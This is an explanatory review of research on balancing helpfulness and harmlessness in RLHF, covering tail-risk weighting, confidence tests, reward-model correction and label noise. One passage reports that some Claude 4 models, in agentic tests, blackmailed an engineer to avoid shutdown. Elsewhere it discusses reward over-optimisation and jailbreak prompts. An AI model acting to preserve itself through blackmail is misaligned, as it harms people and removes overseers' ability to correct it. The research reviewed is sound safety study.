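The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven kinds of weights and compared the results with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. They set $\kappa$ to 10. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they gave Safe RLHF a comparable limit of −10. VaR and CVaR used the 90% level. The Wang and power weights also rise towards the worst responses.

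The team used its own cost model to measure the share of safe responses on familiar kinds of prompts, and the reward model to measure helpfulness. For HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini picked the less harmful of two responses. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Safe responses | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: won / tied / lost | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
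|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% | Similar |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% | Lower |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% | Lower |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% | Lower |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 25% / 50% / 26% | Similar |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% | Similar |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% | Similar |

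Not every variant of RAD produced more safe responses than the baselines, contrary to the paper's summary. Equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF, and VaR did worse on average. VaR's share of safe responses also varied by about 10 percentage points between runs, so a developer who trained it once could have got a much better or worse model than the table suggests.

The gains of the better RAD variants probably come from their weights rather than from RAD's reinforcement learning algorithm, which differs from Safe RLHF's. RAD with equal weights uses the same algorithm as those variants but performs only about as well as Safe RLHF.

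As its definition implies, CVaR's worst responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's according to the cost model, but its average cost was higher. Its reduction in average cost from the starting model was about 8% smaller. The training objective gave little reward for making responses safer once they were out of the worst tenth. CVaR also lost helpfulness, as did VaR and the linear weights.

Exponential weights look like the best compromise, with 96% safe responses, no clear loss of helpfulness and a lead of eight percentage points on HarmBench. But picking the best of seven variants after seeing the results tends to overstate how good that variant is. Neither the RAD nor the HC-RLHF study reports a test for over-refusal such as XSTest, and a reward model's helpfulness score is a weak substitute for one.

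### What each method protects against

HC-RLHF protects against *sampling error*, the chance that a model looks safer on a sample than it is on average. Its t-test assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". With 4,000 prompts, the approximation should be good unless a few costs are enormous. A developer who doesn't want to rely on it can use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known range for the costs. If costs lie between −20 and 20, the margin in the earlier example rises from 0.10 to 0.68.

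RAD applies its limit to quantiles estimated during training and has no final test. A developer could add a test on fresh prompts, which could catch problems such as the differences between runs of the VaR variant.

For *rare harms*, by contrast, a limit on CVaR is stricter than HC-RLHF. Suppose one response in a hundred has a cost of +20 and all the others have a cost of −2. The average cost is −1.78, which satisfies both HC-RLHF's pessimistic training condition and its test. The average over the worst tenth of responses is +0.2, so a CVaR limit of zero would reject the policy.

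Even CVaR at the 90% level protects poorly against rarer disasters. If only one response in a thousand has a cost of +20, the average of the worst tenth is −1.78 and the policy looks fine. A stricter level, such as the worst thousandth, would reveal the problem but is hard to train on, because a batch of 128 responses has an 88% chance of containing none of these high-cost responses.

Neither method protects against errors in the cost model. In the earlier example, where the cost model underestimated the cost of a full answer, HC-RLHF would calculate an upper bound of about −1.08 on 4,000 test prompts and accept the language model, although its true average cost is above the limit. More test prompts would only bring the bound closer to the cost model's incorrect average.

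HC-RLHF's cost model also lacks a fixed zero point, because Chittepu and colleagues trained it on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the zero in Safe RLHF. An average cost below zero therefore has no definite meaning. This also casts doubt on the finding that the cost model rated at least 97% of HC-RLHF's responses safe. RAD's limit avoids the problem because it compares the policy with the starting model, and adding a constant to every cost changes both equally. RAD's percentages of safe responses still depend on the cost model's cutoff between safe and unsafe.

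Emphasising the tail can make other errors worse. The responses with the highest cost scores include truly harmful ones and harmless ones that the cost model has overrated, like the lock-picking reply that Pandit and colleagues found. CVaR training penalises both heavily, and this may be part of why it lost helpfulness. A harmful response that the model has underrated falls outside the measured tail, so it gets no weight.

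Some guarantees allow for such errors, with restrictions. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents an algorithm that limits the probability of returning a policy worse than the initial one under the true reward, which the algorithm never observes. The paper tests it in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated control tasks, and not on language models.

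*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and filters its responses. People rate several responses to each prompt in a set. The method then finds the loosest cut-off on an automatic harm score that keeps an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the human ratings at or below a target. After release, the model generates responses until one scores below the cut-off, or declines to answer.

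With enough rated prompts, this guarantee holds no matter how poorly the automatic score agrees with people. An unreliable score makes the system slower but not less safe, because the model has to discard more responses. Chen and colleagues saw this in experiments, though they used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters and a deliberately biased version of that classifier as the automatic score.

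*New prompts* can invalidate all of these confidence bounds, because each holds only if future prompts resemble the ones used to calculate it. Suppose 1% of test prompts are jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) with an average cost of +10, and the rest average −0.5. The overall average is about −0.4, so the model could easily pass HC-RLHF's test. If a successful jailbreak spreads after release and such prompts rise to 10% of the total, the average becomes +0.55. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that its guarantee can weaken when the share of harmful prompts changes or when they are phrased in new ways.

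RAD offers no guarantee for new prompts, but its HarmBench results give some reason to think that giving more weight to the worst responses helps. The two variants whose weights rise least towards the worst responses, equal weights and Wang weights, were the only ones that didn't beat Safe RLHF. The others beat it by 4 to 10 percentage points. Each variant had three training runs, and results often varied between runs by as much as those leads, so the pattern could still be partly chance.

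## When responses or prompts move away from the training data

HC-RLHF's guarantee can fail when prompts change after release, and reward and cost models become less reliable as training changes the policy's responses. Anthropic's 2022 team dealt with changing responses by collecting new comparisons about once a week, which is slow and expensive. Several methods from 2025 are designed to get some of the same benefit from comparisons a developer already has. Much of this research measures only helpfulness or only harmlessness, so conclusions about how to balance them are partly inference.

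### Why a reward model becomes a biased guide

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains over-optimisation as a statistical problem. No reward model matches human judgement everywhere, so some errors are unavoidable. Training minimises the average loss on the starting model's responses, so errors on responses that the starting model rarely generates have little effect on the loss. Once the policy begins to generate those responses often, the reward model becomes less accurate on average for the policy's output.

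Suppose a reward model can judge summaries only by their length. Raters like medium-length summaries best and are evenly split between short and long ones. The starting model writes 60% short, 30% medium and 10% long summaries, so the reward model's training data contain six times as many short–medium pairs as medium–long pairs. The reward model therefore learns that longer is better. Training the policy on this reward shifts its output to 10% short, 30% medium and 60% long summaries. The reward model still scores longer summaries higher, even though that rule is mostly wrong for the summaries the policy now writes.

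More comparisons from the starting model wouldn't help, because they would contain the same proportions. Ackermann and colleagues show that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

### Importance weighting

Their remedy is to refit the reward model on the old comparisons, weighted as if the current policy had written them. Let $\ell(y)$ be the loss on a response $y$. Its average over the current policy's responses is

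$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)\,\ell(y)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\,\ell(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the starting model's responses, with each loss multiplied by a ratio of probabilities. A preference pair contains two responses, so its weight is the product of two ratios:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

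The rater's choice doesn't appear in the weight, because raters would judge the same two responses alike whichever model wrote them. The method therefore needs no new labels.

For example, a pair might have one medium and one long summary. The medium summary is as likely as before, so its ratio is 1. The long summary's probability has risen from 10% to 60%, so its ratio is 6, and the pair gets a weight of 6. The table gives the same calculation for all pairs of different lengths.

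| Pair | Raters prefer | Share of the original data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | Medium | 36% | 1/6 | 6% |
| Medium and long | Medium | 6% | 6 | 36% |
| Short and long | Neither | 12% | 1 | 12% |

After weighting, medium–long pairs dominate, and the refitted reward model learns that shorter is better. This is the right advice for the current policy, but it will become wrong if the summaries get too short again. Strictly, the reward model needs refitting after every change to the policy. That would cost far too much, so the method, OCRM, works in rounds:

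1. Collect labelled pairs of responses from the starting model and fit a reward model to them.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate new weights for the original pairs and refit the reward model.
4. Move the reference for the KL penalty from the starting model to the current policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate there. Then return to step 2.

Refitting the reward model more often gave worse results. The team suspects this is because the training algorithm has to relearn its estimates of expected reward for each new reward model, and those estimates are poor at first.

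### Results on summaries and chat

In the main experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human raters. It labelled the training pairs and later judged how often each policy's response beat the reference response in the dataset. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model, was another baseline.

| Task | Model | Before preference training | DPO | Standard RLHF | OCRM, three rounds |
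|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large. With Pythia 1B, the 11-point gain over standard RLHF is much larger than the differences between the team's three training runs. The chat gains are only about three points, each from a single run, so they could be due to chance.

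It is less clear that importance weighting caused the improvement. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the ratios used as weights can become enormous. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio is about 17,000, and a few pairs could dominate the fit. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001. That turns a weight of one million into 1.014 and a weight of one millionth into 0.986, so nearly all pairs count about the same.

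Another experiment suggests that much of the gain came from the fourth step. With Pythia 1B on summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without refitting the reward model. The experiment did not test refitting with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting.

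The best evidence for the principle comes from a two-dimensional toy problem with the weights at full strength. Standard training first improved the true reward and then made it worse, while three rounds of weighted refitting came close to the best possible result.

To calculate the weights, a developer also needs to know how likely each response was under the model that wrote it. This is easy if the developer generated the responses, but much harder with a dataset such as HH-RLHF, which pools responses from several sources.

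OCRM's experiments measured a single overall quality score, not harmlessness, so its effect on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness is an inference. A developer with separate reward and cost models would presumably have to correct both. In Anthropic's 2022 assistant, harmlessness scores left the familiar range while helpfulness scores did not. Two models can therefore become inaccurate at different rates, and correcting only one could shift the balance as much as correcting neither.

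### Low training error is not enough

Importance weighting can only use responses that appear in the data. Lukas Fluri, a co-author of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), explains in a summary of the paper why missing responses matter. The paper examines when a reward model with low average error on its training distribution is certain to produce a good policy. It measures failure by *regret*, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

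If every combination of prompt and response has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. However, the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest combination. If that probability is one in a billion, the error must be less than a billionth of the range of the rewards, which no developer could verify.

For any fixed error limit $\varepsilon$, the guarantee fails if some bad policy produces only responses that together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model could give those responses the highest score, score all others correctly, and still stay within the limit. A policy that maximises the score would then produce those responses.

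The KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. The theorem for RLHF assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that, for every prompt, it gives at least one bad response a sufficiently low probability. Both assumptions are plausible for language models, which spread a tiny share of their probability over a vast number of possible responses.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain harmful response one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by seven points but gives all other responses the same score. With $\beta=0.5$, the harmful response becomes about 1.2 million times as likely relative to the rest, and the optimised policy writes it more than half the time. This mistake adds only 0.000007 points to the average error on the reference policy's own responses. A dataset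 of 100,000 pairs would probably not contain the response at all, so no weighting of the pairs could reveal the mistake.

Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that learns to refuse harmful requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, such as one that replaces every space with a cat emoji, and some styles will be almost absent from the training data. The reward model could then overrate harmful answers in those styles. More varied data helps only up to a point, because with an error limit of 1% and 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one style must make up 1% or less of the data, however the developer divides it.

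These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to produce it, and deep learning often does better than its worst case. The theory also assumes a single true reward and doesn't measure helpfulness or harmlessness. For balancing the two, it suggests that good accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule out a serious error in either score.

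### Adapting to new responses without new labels

Another approach uses the policy's current responses but doesn't ask anyone to label them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, do this with a method called DIAL. Their reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, and calculates the score from it. DIAL trains the model on two tasks at once:

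- It fits the preferences in the old, labelled data as usual.
- It makes embeddings of the new, unlabelled responses hard to tell apart from those of the old ones. A second small network, the critic, estimates how far apart the two groups are, and the reward model learns to reduce that distance.

The hope is that good new responses will end up near good old ones and bad near bad, so that the old preferences carry over. Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound:

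$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on old data}+\frac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and $K$ limits how quickly the score can change between similar inputs. Reducing the distance doesn't ensure that the right groups match. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the model could use a shortcut to align the two groups without learning the intended concept. In safety training, it might place new responses that combine a warning with dangerous instructions next to older, harmless responses that also contain warnings.

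One experiment used DIAL during reinforcement learning on XSTest's safe and unsafe requests. After each pass through 227 prompts, the policy wrote one new response to each, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses. Over three runs, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model.

This experiment covers both goals but combines them into one score, the share of prompts on which the policy correctly complies or refuses. If half the prompts are safe, a model that correctly handles 90% of those and 70% of the unsafe ones scores the same as a model with those percentages reversed. The gain could come from less over-refusal, fewer harmful answers or both. Because the policy was trained on XSTest prompts, its result is not comparable with that of a model that was not.

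*Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to give the benefit of fresh responses without repeatedly generating them. The method assumes that safety training mostly changes which responses a model prefers, not which ones it can write. If so, a developer can generate responses once and keep updating their ranking.

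Their method first samples several responses to each safety prompt from the starting model. A lightweight reward model then reads the language model's internal activations and estimates how safe each response is. For every pair, the difference between the two estimates gives a confidence $\gamma$ that the first response really is better, and DPO trains on the mixed loss

$$\gamma\,\ell(y_1\text{ better})+(1-\gamma)\,\ell(y_2\text{ better})$$

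With $\gamma=0.9$, the policy learns to prefer the first response about 90% of the time instead of treating the label as certain. The reward model keeps learning during training because the activations change along with the policy.

On Llama-2-7B, two safety classifiers flagged an average of 25.7% of responses to red-teaming prompts after ordinary DPO, 21.4% after re-ranking and 17.1% with repeated fresh sampling. Re-ranking therefore achieved about half the reduction that fresh sampling did. It took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, while fresh sampling took 688 times as much.

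Much of that gain seems to come from the initial sampling. Plain DPO on pairs that the lightweight reward model selected reduced the average to 22.8%, so the changing confidence accounts for only about 1.4 points. The benefit varied between models. On Llama-2-13B, the average fell only from 25.7% to 24.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, Deng and colleagues report a fall from 10.8% to 5.9%, but the six results behind the 5.9% figure average 7.2%.

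The main experiments measure only safety. In a small additional check on ordinary requests, two reward models scored the method slightly higher than DPO, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 45.9% to 43.5%. These results are too limited to show how the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness changed.

### Unfamiliar prompts after release

RAD's HarmBench results gave weak evidence that training on the worst responses helps with unfamiliar prompts. Safety standards may also change after release, but the next two studies deal with new situations under much the same standards.

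Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) measured helpfulness and harmlessness on familiar and unfamiliar prompts in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a student workshop paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL. They trained LLaMA-7B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety data, using DPO and three other methods: PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm with a separate reward model; KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning.

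A larger language model judged how often each policy gave a harmful answer to a harmful request or refused a harmless one. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are sets of harmful prompts from outside the training data.

| Training | Harmful answers: familiar prompts | Harmful answers: BeaverTails | Harmful answers: DataAdvisor | False refusals: highest of three instruction sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% | 1.3% |
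| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% | 1.5% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% | 1.5% |

On familiar prompts, KTO looks slightly safer than PPO. But on DataAdvisor, KTO gives a harmful answer 37.1% of the time, while PPO almost never does. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed this difference.

However, this ranking doesn't hold for every base model, and the choice of base model can matter as much as the choice of method. When the team repeated the experiment with Qwen2, leaving out PPO, the model trained with KTO gave harmful answers to about 16% of the DataAdvisor prompts and the one trained with DPO to 42%, the reverse of their order on LLaMA.

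False refusals were rare for every method, but the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, not borderline ones like those in XSTest. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is clearer in how well refusals explain the problem or offer a safe alternative. PPO was slightly safer than DPO but considerably less helpful when it refused. On DataAdvisor, its responses were at least as good as the reference in 22% of cases, compared with 56% for DPO.

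Janiak and colleagues set PPO's penalty to keep the KL divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply when the policy drifted further. Measuring drift can therefore help detect changes in the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, although the safe distance probably depends on the model and the data.

The study also tested re-ranking by using PPO's reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from the starting model. Even with more random sampling, which gave the reward model more varied responses to choose from, 74% of the chosen responses to DataAdvisor prompts were harmful, compared with 2% for PPO. The reward model worked much better for training the policy than for choosing among a few existing responses.

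New uses can be further from the training data than new questions are. Nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness training for its Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. Some of the models misbehaved in tests where they acted on their own, for example by reading company email and blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to gaps in the safety training rather than to rewards that had encouraged the behaviour.

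Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 fictional dilemmas, similar to those in the test, in which the assistant behaves well. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics, it fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the test score had become less informative about how the model would behave in other situations.

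A less similar dataset worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, without using tools or taking action itself. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model matched the best result from the test-like cases, which took about 28 times as much data, and it also did better in the audits. Response quality was crucial. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's guidance, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

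The scores used in training were also unreliable in these unfamiliar situations. When the team used the preference model from Claude's RLHF training to select good example responses, it did even worse than a prompted language model. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated on good behaviour in such cases. More reinforcement learning against its scores might therefore have reinforced the wrong behaviour.

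The main results measure misbehaviour, not helpfulness, so any effect on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness is again an inference. A model that had become reluctant to act would also avoid blackmail. The advice data seems less likely to teach such reluctance, because its examples give thoughtful help with difficult questions, but confirming this would require a test on legitimate tasks that call for decisive action.

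## Mislabelled preferences and reward errors

Reward and cost models can be wrong even about familiar prompts and responses, because raters sometimes mislabel them. The effect on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on which goal's labels contain more mistakes and on whether the policy can learn to exploit the resulting errors.

### How label noise shifts the balance

In the simplest model of label noise, every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping. If careful raters would prefer one response with probability $p$, it wins in the data with probability

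$$p_{\text{noisy}}=(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon$$

The Bradley-Terry formula converts each probability into a gap between the two responses' scores.

| Careful raters agree | Gap with clean labels | Gap with 10% flips | Gap with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 90% of the time | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 99% of the time | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.83 |

These figures assume that the reward model fits the noisy probabilities exactly, which requires plenty of data and a flexible enough model. Noise shrinks the largest gaps most. With clean labels, the gap at 99% agreement is about twice the gap at 90%, but with 30% of labels flipped the two are nearly equal. A cost model trained on such labels would hardly distinguish a severe harm from a moderate one.

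Careful raters comparing a full and a partial answer to the question about household chemicals find the full answer more helpful 80% of the time (a reward gap of 1.39) and more harmful 90% of the time (a gap of 2.20). With equal weights, the partial answer scores 0.81 higher. If 30% of the labels for both goals flip, the gaps shrink to 0.49 and 0.66, and the partial answer still scores 0.17 higher. But if 30% of the harm labels flip and the helpfulness labels stay correct, harmlessness has less influence despite the equal weights, and the full answer scores 0.72 higher.

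Raising the weight on harm is only a partial fix. A weight of 3.3 restores the gap of 2.20 for a pair with 90% agreement but brings the gap for a pair with 99% agreement to only 2.7, short of 4.60.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the data. The average score gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for the model with 2 billion. A model that fit the flipped labels exactly would lose half its gap at 25% or below, so the larger model lost less than an exact fit predicts. Ranking accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a substantial change in the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

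Random flips may also understate the harm from real mistakes, which probably cluster on close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between two responses and then sometimes saw the one they had rejected, presented as their choice. They noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps, which suggests that they held many of their preferences weakly.

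It isn't obvious whether helpfulness or harmlessness has the noisier labels. Early in the work on *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, disagreements about harmlessness made a large part of the rankings unusable. Agreement later rose from 60–70% to around 90%. When Chehbouni and colleagues relabelled 400 of the HH-RLHF responses, the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes a much stronger harmlessness signal in PKU-SafeRLHF, the Peking group's public dataset, than in HH-RLHF. And in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons stayed at 74% or higher under every noise setting except fully random labels. Developers therefore have to measure the noise separately for each goal in their own data.

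### SelectiveRM: leaving suspect labels out

If every label is equally likely to flip, a developer who knows the rate can correct for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) changes the loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. One loss with this property is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{label})-\varepsilon\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Suppose they mislabel 5% of easy pairs and 40% of technical ones, and one pair in five is technical, so the overall error rate is 12%. If careful raters would agree 90% of the time on both kinds, the labels will have 86% agreement on easy pairs and 58% on technical ones. Correcting both for 12% noise gives 97% and 61%. The reward model becomes overconfident about easy pairs and still greatly understates the difference between technical responses, which may include the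 dangerous ones.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, avoid estimating an error rate for each kind of example. Their method, SelectiveRM, assumes that similar texts deserve similar labels, and leaves out labels that don't fit this pattern. It learns from single responses labelled good or bad, not from pairs:

1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, $z$. The reward model predicts a score, $\hat r$, for each one.
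2. For every label $r_i$ and every prediction $\hat r_j$, the method calculates a matching cost, which is low if the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction:

$$C_{ij}=\|z_i-z_j\|^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

3. Optimal transport, the technique behind RAD's comparison of costs, finds the cheapest way to match labels with predictions. It has to match only a fraction $\kappa$ of them.
4. The reward model trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats with its new predictions.

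For example, a batch might contain five nearly identical answers about storing bleach, four labelled "safe" and one labelled "unsafe". The reward model gives each a 90% chance of being safe. Matching a "safe" label to its prediction gives a loss of about 0.11, compared with 2.30 for the "unsafe" label. With $\kappa=0.8$, the method matches the four "safe" labels and ignores the "unsafe" one.

Pan and colleagues set $\kappa$ to one minus the noise rate, which they estimate with Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels. The estimates range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for SHP, another dataset with human labels. The estimate for HH-RLHF is 39%, which may be too high. It covers 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, so the team seems to have treated each response as good or bad separately. If so, when a rater correctly picks the less harmful of two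 bad responses, the label would look like an error because it marks a bad response as good.

To test SelectiveRM, the team flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and measured the squared error of the predicted scores on clean test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of 15 other noise-handling methods | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
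| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three datasets, though its lead over the best alternative was small. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a version that did this without comparing texts had an error of 0.062, while one that compared texts but had to match every label had an error of 0.072. The description of the flips gives one error rate for good labels and another for bad ones, so the experiment doesn't seem to test the uneven noise that motivated the method.

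The team also trained two policies with the resulting reward models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7% with ordinary reward training to 74.5% on HarmBench, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on a set of jailbreaks designed to elicit toxic text. The gains on LLaMA2-7B were between one and four percentage points. Under the judge's instructions, any firm refusal counts as safe, and the team didn't measure helpfulness after training, so part of the gain could come from over-refusal.

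#### Rare but correct safety labels

SelectiveRM could discard some of the most valuable safety labels. For example, an answer full of sound cleaning advice might recommend one dangerous mixture. Its text would resemble hundreds of safe answers, so the reward model would probably predict that it is safe. If a chemist correctly labelled it unsafe, the label would conflict with that prediction, and the method ignores this kind of mismatch. SelectiveRM might also discard a correct "safe" label on an answer about killing a Linux process because it looks wrong among labels for violent requests. Discarding it would encourage over-refusal.

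The method also discards a fixed share of labels, regardless of how many are wrong. If 100 labels in 1,000 are wrong and $\kappa$ is 0.8, at least 100 of the 200 discarded labels are correct. A discarded label can return later if the reward model's predictions change, but a rare label has few similar examples that could change them.

The theory doesn't rule out the method discarding correct labels on rare examples, because its tighter error bound covers only the examples the method keeps. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs correct labels to be more consistent with similar texts than incorrect ones are. Losing a few rare labels would barely change the average error on a test set. A better check would be to add some expert-verified rare cases to the training data and count how many the method leaves out.

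### Asking for more feedback where the models disagree

A developer can ask someone to review a suspicious case again instead of discarding it. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) look for such cases by comparing the reward model's scores with the policy's probabilities for the same responses. If the policy rarely writes a response that the reward model scores highly, the reward model may have learned a preference that the policy hasn't, or neither model may have learned about that kind of case. In one example, neither had been trained on environmental damage, and the reward model gave a high score to advice on hiding toxic waste. The disagreement doesn't show which explanation is right, so the method sends both kinds of case for feedback.

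It uses two measures. The conflict score, PACS, applies to a single response:

$$\text{PACS}(x,y)=\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from several responses to the same prompt. A response whose reward is 1.2 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 0.8 standard deviations below average has a PACS of 2.

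The Kendall-Tau measure compares how the two models rank all the responses to a prompt. It takes the number of response pairs they order the same way, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite.

The full procedure, SHF-CAS, works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the policy.
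2. Select prompts with a Kendall-Tau value below one threshold and an average PACS above another. If there are too many for the feedback budget, keep those with the highest PACS.
3. Collect feedback on the selected responses and use it to refine the reward model.
4. Train the policy with the refined reward model, and repeat if any budget remains.

Liu and colleagues tested it with deliberately incomplete models. For safety, they trained the policy on seven categories of harm and the reward model on eight, with only one in common. For helpfulness, they trained each on a different 30% of the data, with a small overlap. A stronger reward model or GPT-4o supplied the feedback instead of people. The table shows results with the highest PACS threshold.

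| Training | Source of feedback | Safety: average cost (lower is safer) | Helpfulness: average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Feedback on random responses | Stronger reward model | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Feedback on random responses | GPT-4o | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| SHF-CAS | Stronger reward model | −2.90 | 3.36 |
| SHF-CAS | GPT-4o | −3.53 | 3.31 |

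SHF-CAS improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more than the same amount of random feedback did. The gains with GPT-4o are reassuring because they can't come simply from copying the reward model that supplied the other feedback.

The reason for the higher threshold's success is less clear. Liu and colleagues say that it selects more informative cases, so less feedback produces better results. But the random comparison also improved as the threshold rose, even though it used fewer responses and didn't select them for conflict. With feedback from the stronger reward model, its average cost fell from 2.27 to −0.64. Something else must have contributed, perhaps variation between training runs.

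The method also can't find errors that the policy and the reward model share. If the policy often gives stock refusals and the reward model overrates them, as in Anthropic's 2022 project, there is no conflict to detect. Response length may also cause false alarms, because a long response usually has a lower total probability than a short one, regardless of quality.

Liu and colleagues trained for safety and helpfulness separately, so their results don't show how targeted feedback changes the balance. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train for both goals together and choose which goal's label to collect for each pair of responses. They estimate how likely each goal's label is to favour the first response, and compare this with the policy's preference. Suppose the first response is a full answer, which the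 policy prefers with probability 0.9. If the estimates are 0.88 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, the harmlessness label is likely to change the policy much more. The method also favours labels that would change the policy in new ways.

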